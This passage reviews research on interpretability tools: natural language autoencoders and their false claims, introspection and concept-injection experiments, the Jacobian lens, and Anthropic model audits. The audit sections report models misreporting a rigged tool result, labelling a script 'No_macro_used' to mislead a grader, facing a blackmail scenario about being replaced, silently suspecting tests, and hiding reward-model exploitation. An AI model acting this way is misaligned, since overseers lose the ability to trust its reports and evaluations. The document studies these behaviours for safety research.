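Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The text contradicted or did not support more than 75 percent of the NLAs' claims, and the figure for Qwen2.5-7B was 93 percent. For a passage that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description gave three other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

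Yet a language model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. A description that gets every name wrong can still identify the passage as a short biography that is about to give someone's full name, and this may be enough to recognise the continuation.

### Training an NLA on false descriptions

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to imitate Claude's guesses, so its claims might depend on how good those guesses are. In an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers used Anthropic's released code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, one with a normal warm start and one with a warm start in which Claude wrote false statements related to the text. For a passage about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

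After the NLAs were trained, another Claude model judged how well each one's claims fitted the text. The researchers called claims that fitted the text "plausible" rather than "true" because nobody knows exactly what the activations represent.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
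| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made the second NLA's claims slightly more plausible but the normal NLA's claims much less plausible.

Training did remove some useless text. In another run, the researchers ended every warm-start description with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer dropped it within 100 training steps, presumably because a sentence that is identical for every activation takes up space and gives the reconstructor no information. False statements that vary with the activation can be informative, so training doesn't necessarily remove them.

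In the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when asked to make everything up, and the verbalizer learned to do the same. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal descriptions, which is about the last token, scored 0.67. Much of the score may come from a few correct words about the end of the text.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as Anthropic used. Its percentages should not be applied to Claude, since the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions were far more accurate even though it explained less of the variance (about 0.61). But the comparison between the two Qwen NLAs still clearly shows that a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a truthful description.

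It is less clear whether training generally makes descriptions less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

### Why good reconstruction does not make the words true

The reconstructor needs a description that distinguishes one activation from others. Suppose a verbalizer writes "Ohio" whenever an activation represents Texas, and "Peru" whenever it represents California. The reconstructor can learn both substitutions and rebuild the activations perfectly, even though every description is false. Šekrst and Geld's main argument is that the text identifies the activation without necessarily describing it.

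False claims can also survive because the reconstructor doesn't use them. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and changed each one to a false alternative. Reconstruction became detectably worse for only about 2 percent of them. This is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that the reconstructor uses. But replacing the descriptions' content words with blanks ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing did not, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

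The score can fail to reward true information, too. Lek and colleagues consider activations scaled to length 1, as in NLA training. For a given description *z*, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can achieve is

lowest error = 2 − 2‖*μ*(*z*)‖

where *μ*(*z*) is the average of all the activations that could have led to that description. Imagine that an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The average of the four is zero, so the lowest error is 2. A description that says "left or right" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbalizer gets no reward for this correct and useful statement.

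Longer training can therefore improve the score without making the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained 12 NLAs for Qwen3-8B. All their measures of usefulness rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at naming a plausible method for solving a maths problem and at revealing when a book was written, while reconstruction continued to improve.

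### Ways to check or improve the claims

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text". Anthropic also advises reading the descriptions for their themes and looking for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more often true. Checking for repetition should help catch random errors, but it should help less with systematic ones, because a verbalizer that always wrote "Ohio" for Texas could repeat the mistake at every position.

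Another check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were noisy, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this only a weak test of a single claim. A false claim would also pass the test if it were part of a code that the reconstructor used to rebuild the activation.

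Researchers can check an NLA's descriptions without relying on its own score by steering the model, changing the prompt, tracing the answer with an attribution graph or searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such methods to corroborate their findings about particular Claude models. The check still has to test the specific claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that making a prompt more realistic could change a verbalizer's description that the model believes it is being tested, even if the activation represented only the prompt's artificial style.

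Lek and colleagues tried to make the descriptions more accurate by replacing the usual training score with one that solves the left-or-right problem. Their method, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to an activation and has the reconstructor remove it with the help of the description. If the noisy activation could have come from "right" or "up", the description "left or right" rules out "up", so the verbalizer is rewarded for producing it. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma-3-12B and from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions remained about as useful for prediction, but the text still didn't support most of their claims.

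Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly for the last 50 training steps. A language model compared each description with the text and its likely continuations, rewarding correct claims and penalising false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, it described an announcement about a Korean language programme as an "academic event or presentation".

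The scoring rules ignored claims about the model's inner state because the judge could not check them. The method therefore mainly corrects statements that a reader could already check against the text. It may also make a verbalizer's claims about reasoning more accurate, but the reward does not measure this.

Dingeto's solution, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers while the model under study is being trained, which makes chosen facts easy to read from its activations. An independent probe can then check a verbalizer's claims about those facts. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe scored a true claim above a false one 96 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent without RECAP. When Dingeto edited false descriptions to get the best possible reconstruction score, the probe was still right 95 percent of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to chance. However,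 someone has to choose the facts in advance, and developers would have to train their models differently.

### Whether a verbalizer reveals more than the text

A verbalizer could give a correct answer by recovering the input text from the activation and adding information from its own training. Its description would then reveal little about the model under study.

Li and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks could not rule this out. The benchmark questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. In Llama 3.1 8B, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA answered 64 percent correctly, but the same model got 64 percent when it just read the text and the question. Patchscopes got 38 percent. They also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answering from that text worked about as well as the LatentQA verbalizer on most kinds of question.

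They then invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained a model on their biographies. The model learned these facts, but verbalizers that had not seen the biographies got every question wrong. After the researchers trained a verbalizer on similar biographies, it could answer some of the questions.

To find out where those answers came from, the researchers applied the trained verbalizer to an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on the invented people. The verbalizer still gave the expected details in 12 to 45 percent of cases, depending on the question. The activations could have indicated which person the text mentioned, but the details must have come from the verbalizer's own training or from guessing.

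These experiments used Patchscopes and LatentQA, but the same concern applies to NLAs because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study, including what that model has learned. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes this problem in tests on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics. The oracle had already learned the censored facts, and it answered more readily when it received no activations.

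Some evidence suggests that verbalizers can reveal more than a reader would get from the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer an author's age or native language, or the period in which a book was written. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, the model was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The activations apparently contained conclusions that the model did not report when asked. But the evidence for those conclusions was in the text, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B by reading the text alone.

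A secret learned in training is a better test because the prompt need not contain it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained version and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. The subtraction probably helped by removing much of what the two models shared, including information about the prompt.

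### From one activation to an answer

Even a true description of an activation does not explain how the model reached its answer. In the Dallas prompt, a verbalizer could correctly output "Texas" for the activations at both "Dallas" and the last token, but this would not show that only the activation at "Dallas" helps produce "Austin".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs describe what an activation contains at one point and can't currently show how information combines across layers or what algorithm the model uses. Bazzani and Mossing gave their verbalizer the activations from 28 layers, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. This made some information easier to find, such as a concept they had injected at an early layer. But the output still only described what the activations contained, and didn't test which parts affected the answer.

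An evaluation that Bazzani and Mossing cite looked for reasoning in NLA descriptions of Gemma-3-27B as it answered competition maths problems without writing any steps. On 123 of the easiest problems, the model got 45 right. About three-quarters of the descriptions for those answers contained hints of a method or calculation that could have led to the result. Only 16 percent resembled a chain of reasoning, compared with one of the 78 descriptions for wrong answers.

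The verbalizer might have invented even the good examples. When the researchers asked Claude to write fake descriptions from the problem statements alone, the best of ten gave reconstructions as good as the real description did. A verbalizer that can work out the problem and the likely answer from an activation could make up plausible steps between them, much as a model can when asked to explain itself.

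A more practical test is whether NLAs help people predict how a model's behaviour would change if the prompt were different. According to Bazzani and Mossing, Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs and several other tools for reading activations gave no improvement over reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with another prompt. If so, even with better verbalizers, researchers would still have to change the prompt or the activations and run the model again to find out.

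## What models can report about their own workings

A model might describe its own activations better than a verbalizer does, because it can read them while it writes. Researchers call this kind of advantage over outside observers privileged access. Barez and colleagues list the claim that models have it as one of the field's core hypotheses.

### Knowing more than an outside observer

A model can describe itself correctly without privileged access to its internal states. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this to someone who reads a thermometer and correctly concludes that they have a fever. Anyone else could have reached the same conclusion from the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it reveals a model's internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same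 amount of computation.

They were responding to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), in which Comşa and Shanahan use a weaker standard. Their example is a model that correctly judged its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly software picks the next token from the model's probabilities.

Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a sentence and report whether their temperature was high or low. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and after a factual one they answered "low", whatever the real setting was. The models then judged the temperature behind one another's sentences. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's.

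This undermines one supposed example of introspection, but temperature is unusually hard for a model to detect. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so no activation contains it, and the model can only infer it from the words it has generated.

Models do better at predicting their own behaviour, but mostly after training. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that without training, most models' predictions about themselves matched another model's behaviour about as well as their own. After training, a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour could.

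### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked whether the same is true of a model's internals. They trained "explainer" models on three kinds of question about a target model, and used other interpretability methods to get the right answers:

- **What does a feature respond to?** The explainer receives the feature's direction in place of a word's vector and describes the text that activates it. The right answers are automated labels for sparse autoencoder features, taken from Neuronpedia.
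- **What does patching do?** The researchers patch activations from "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the answer changes, and to what.
- **What does removing part of the prompt do?** The target answers a multiple-choice question with and without a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether removing the hint changes the answer, and what the new answer is.

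The target model in the first task was Llama-3.1-8B. The first column shows how closely the descriptions matched the labels of features that were not in the training data. The second shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted where in a text the described pattern appears. Both scales go up to 100.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76 | 50 |
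| Llama-3-8B (its predecessor) | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (its chat version) | 77 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (a larger relative) | 74 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B (another family) | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40 | 43 |

The target explained itself much better than Qwen did, but two closely related models did about as well as the target on new features. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. Llama-3.1-70B's vectors have a different length, so it needs a map to translate the target's activations into its own format. Fitting this map in advance raised the model's score on whole activations from 13 to 34, so a less similar model can get part of the advantage this way.

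Similar activations also reduce the amount of training data needed. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama reached 71 to 80 percent of its final scores on new features, while Qwen reached 24 to 35 percent.

The other two tasks used Qwen3-8B as the target. After training, Qwen predicted the result of patching exactly right in 64 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for a trained Llama. For removing hints, the figures were 83 and 58 percent. Before training, Qwen had scored 5 percent on patching and 9 percent on hints. It had also rarely reported that the hint mattered (8.6 percent of cases), although the hint changed the answer in about half the cases.

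This is a large improvement on the explanations in earlier hint experiments, which usually didn't mention the hint. But a retrained copy of Qwen still knows most of what Qwen knows, so it may work out what it would answer without the hint and compare the two answers, which is a simpler explanation than introspection. Its prediction would then be useful, but it wouldn't be a report of how the hint had its effect. Li and colleagues also note that training changes the explainer, so strictly speaking it is no longer the model it describes. They recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

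### Injecting a concept

In another kind of experiment, researchers change a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices, without training it to answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Claude models from 2024 and 2025. To get a vector for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector to the model's activations.

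A model with the concept "bread" added to its activations will tend to talk about bread, and it could infer the injection from its own words. A trial therefore counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept, named the concept correctly and answered coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

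The yes-or-no question matters because a model asked "What are you thinking about?" could begin "I am thinking about" and then output "bread" because the injection makes that word likely. To answer "yes" first, the model must in some way register that something is unusual. Lindsey argues that this is indirect evidence that the model represents its own state, but did not find that representation.

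Failures were often strange. For example, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even in successful trials, Lindsey could check only that the model had noticed an injection and named it, so its descriptions of how the thought felt may have been confabulations.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model why it gave an answer. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model often accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. Since the model had never chosen the word, the experiment also shows that such a report can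 depend on the model's internals and still be wrong.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

An injection might simply make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But in small open models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect, though this may not hold for larger models.

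*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54 percent of its coherent answers and Llama in 32 percent. Neither model named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time, and neither reported an injection when there was none.

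Part of this effect was still a tendency to say yes to odd questions. At one of the better settings, Qwen said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought in itself more often than it gave either of those answers. But at many other layers, it said that a different model had received an injection about as often as it said it had received one itself, so its answers at those layers are not evidence of introspection.

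When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75 percent of the time. If it had partly perceived the injected concept, its wrong answers should have been related to that concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual but can't identify it, so they guess. The models may name the right concept mainly because the injection pushes them towards saying it. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model named the right concept far less often.

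*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) describes a mechanism in Gemma3-27B that fits this conclusion. Some features promote the answer "No" by default, and features in earlier layers suppress them in response to injections in many directions. Naming the injected concept relies on mostly separate parts of later layers.

The ability also depends on training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported detecting an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. In the trained model, removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised correct detection from 11 to 64 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 percent. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore prevent it from reporting some of what it otherwise could.

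In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of yes-or-no questions by asking models where the injection was. Each prompt had ten labelled positions, and the model could name one of them or answer "none". Three open models named the right position 44 to 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These figures are somewhat high because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Injecting random vectors of the same size did not work.

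The answers were traced to two groups of attention heads. One influences whether the model reports a position at all, and the other which position it chooses. When the second group's attention was redirected to a different position, the models most often named that position instead. This is good causal evidence that the answer depends on an internal change. But a model that can find a disturbance in its activations can't necessarily explain an ordinary answer, which involves thousands of normal activations and no disturbance.

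### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues look for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words, then study what else that part does.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues used to find "Texas" and "Austin" in the Dallas prompt. For each layer *l*, they compute a matrix

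*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, position *t*)

The derivative records how each number in the final layer's vector changes when each number in an earlier activation changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions *t*, and every *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read an activation *h*, they compute

word probabilities = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

where "norm" rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final vectors into scores for each token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Within a single prompt, an activation may lead to a word for reasons peculiar to that prompt. Averaging leaves its general tendency to make the model say the word, either immediately or later.

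The result is a ranked list of words for every layer and position. For "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, then 42, then 49 appear at the top of the list in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. "Orange" was at the top of the list in the middle of the word "crookedly", although the model wrote nothing about fruit.

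Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that can be made by adding up a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. In a typical activation, about 25 directions are meaningfully active. Together they never account for more than 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations, and the rest lies outside the J-space.

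### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this step, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation:

new activation = *h* + *V*(*c*′ − *c*)

Here *V* contains the two words' directions, *c* is how much of each the activation contains, and *c*′ is *c* with its two numbers swapped. The rest of the activation stays the same. The answer changed to "6".

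Similar swaps on 50 questions produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it computes "8". This is evidence against the concern that the "spider" direction already contained some "8", which would make the test misleading.

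Swaps also changed the model's reports. When it had to think of a sport and then name it, replacing "soccer" with "rugby" made it say "rugby". The method partly guarantees this result, because the lens selects directions that make the model say particular words. For a fairer test, the researchers started with an ordinary concept vector, made as in Lindsey's experiments. They split it into the part in the J-space, which held only 6 to 7 percent of its variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the remainder. When they also stopped the remainder from changing the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

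The lens may also explain some of the wrong guesses in the injection experiments. Without injecting anything, Gurnee and colleagues began the model's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. The claim of an injected thought was false, but the word reflected something in the activations. This may not explain the guess "apple", because Lederman and Mahowald found no comparable early sign of it in Qwen using a simpler lens.

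### Computation outside the J-space

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it was using information about the language by a route that the swap did not affect.

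The same happened with line lengths. A model that continues a text with short lines has to keep track of the number of characters in each line to know when to start the next. No such number appeared in the J-space while the model did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and the model answered 46. When they swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties, the model answered 65, but it still broke its lines in the same places.

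A model can therefore describe its own text correctly using a different representation from the one that controls its behavior. Its statement that the line has 46 characters is true, but it is not a reading of the count that controls the line break.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space more broadly by removing the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions, find answers in a text, classify sentiment and judge whether sentences were grammatical. It became much worse at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets, and did worse on these tasks than the smaller Haiku 4.5. On questions that need an intermediate step, such as the one about the spider, the strongest suppression reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Its performance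 on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it wrote down some of the steps it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

These results suggest that a model can report only a small part of its computation. It may be able to name the intermediate concepts in a chain of reasoning, such as "spider", but not to describe the routine processing that recognised them or kept the sentence grammatical. Variance measures how much activations differ from one another, not how much each part matters, so the 10 percent limit is not the share of its computation that a model can report. The spider swap shows that even a small part can decide an answer.

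People have a similar limitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary written after discussions with Anthropic's team, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note that human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thinking. People invent explanations for many other processes. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, people often defend a choice they did not make after an experimenter secretly switches the options.

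They suggest that Claude's explanation of addition is a similar case, since it describes carrying a one but not the separate estimate of the sum's size. They say the evidence is still incomplete. A direct test would check whether the features for "near 92" lie outside the J-space when Claude adds 36 and 59. They also recommend testing whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge, which would help show when a model can warn people that its answer is unreliable.

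Even information in the J-space may not appear in the model's explanation. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it did not prefer. "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for that option without objecting.

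### Changing behaviour by training reflections

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

The researchers collected 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly finished and interrupted each at a random point with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce reflections that answered these questions, they gave Haiku 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to write the same reflections without them. They trained it only on the reflections, and they did not ask it to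 reflect in the later tests.

In one test, the model continued transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. It then had to report on its progress. On a scale where 0 is an open admission and 1 is presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In a second test, the instructions for a professional role contained a hidden order to deceive the user, and the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

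After training, words such as "honestly" and "ethical" appeared more often in the J-space before the model replied. Removing these words' directions raised the trained model's first score from 0.07 back to 0.22, but left the untrained model's at 0.25. This is good evidence that the training worked through the J-space in that test. The second result is less clear, because removing the directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

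The reflections described what the model ought to consider, and training brought its behaviour closer to them. They did not describe what had caused its earlier actions, so the method does not make explanations more accurate. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that developers could train models to act in line with their explanations, as well as to explain how they act. Either approach could make explanations and behaviour agree more often, but agreement alone would not make an explanation faithful.

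### Limits and newer lenses

The Jacobian lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two unconnected words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal whether the model is thinking that spiders have eight legs. Some lists make no sense to people, and those from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing the model could report or whether the lens cannot read them. They also don't know what causes information to enter the J-space.

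In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version developed in its fellowship programme. The original lens gives every position in the sample texts equal weight, although some produce very noisy derivatives. The new version groups similar activations, computes a separate average for each group, and learns how to weight the groups, which mostly means discarding those that give poor readings. It also traces effects back through the layers differently, using a method from another recent version, the R-lens, to make early layers easier to read.

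According to these preliminary results, the J++ lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the other two.

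## Audits and incident investigations that used interpretability

Anthropic audits its models before release by running them through many simulated tasks and looking for harmful or puzzling behaviour. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools. An auditor has a harder job than an experimenter who has planted a hint, because the auditor starts with a strange answer and doesn't know what caused it. A description of the model's activations is then only a lead, which the auditor has to check in another way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases in which NLAs supplied the lead.

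### A tool that returned 492

Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool output. In one test, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which showed "ends in 91" features active over the original problem and an "ends in 92" feature active over the tool's output. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both the problem and the output, but more strongly to the problem. NLAs and attribution graphs can go wrong in different ways, so their agreement is good evidence of where 491 came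 from. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features to see whether the answer became 492 would be a stronger test.

The graph doesn't show why the model didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Based on the NLA alone, the researchers think the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

### Russian replies to English prompts

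Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have triggered the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The researchers then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to form a fixed representation of the user as really being a speaker of that language.

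This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the user's native language from faint cues. The researchers later found examples of this in the training data.

This is the best-supported of the three cases, because the final check does not depend on interpreting activations. Proving that these examples caused the behaviour would still require training a model without them.

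### A script labelled free of macros

During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The model wrote nothing about why. The NLA's descriptions portrayed the model as reasoning about a grader and using the variable to mislead it.

The independent check here is much weaker. The researchers relied on the experiment in which a different model, Opus 4.6, was offered a reward for even numbers. Editing the NLA's description changed that model's choice. This is evidence that an NLA can pick up a representation of reward that affects what a Claude model does, but it doesn't show why Mythos Preview set the variable. A verbalizer might also write about misleading a grader just because the script contains a false label.

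Anthropic nevertheless announced that NLAs had "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the activations suggested this. Researchers could test that interpretation by removing every sign of a grader from the task and checking whether the model still adds the false label.

### Signs that a model suspects a test

Audits are less informative if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 can blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it. In one run, it chose not to, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA's output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

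To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions did. By this measure, Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16 percent of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive coding but never wrote this down. The figure was 26 percent for a standard coding benchmark and under 1 percent for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* puts unwritten suspicion at about 29 percent in Mythos Preview's behavioural tests.

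Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when that belief should. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering it away lowered it. Making prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried.

These checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but the percentages are not estimates of how often the model was suspicious. In the blackmail simulation, the NLA descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But the suspicion was missing from the descriptions even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to where the model had written it. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model believed a scenario was real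 because the descriptions contain no suspicion.

### Searching for a planted motive

We can't tell from three successful cases how often such leads fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a benchmark with a known answer, using a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that an earlier team had deliberately misaligned.

That team first trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

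The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to find the model's odd habits and also discover that the model knew they exploited known flaws in reward models.

Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded between 12 and 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for agents that had only other interpretability tools or none. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, and the researchers had trained the NLA only on ordinary text, so the descriptions must have drawn on what the misaligned model had learned.

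This is a clear improvement, but the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time. They also had some help from an earlier study, which had found a feature for reward-model bias at the layer where the researchers trained the NLA. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

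The training data was often a better source. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, they usually looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all the training data, they did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected misalignment to start, and the NLA helped.

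The benchmark also only tests whether the auditor finds out what the model has learned. An auditor could succeed without showing that what the model learned caused any particular recipe to contain chocolate.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

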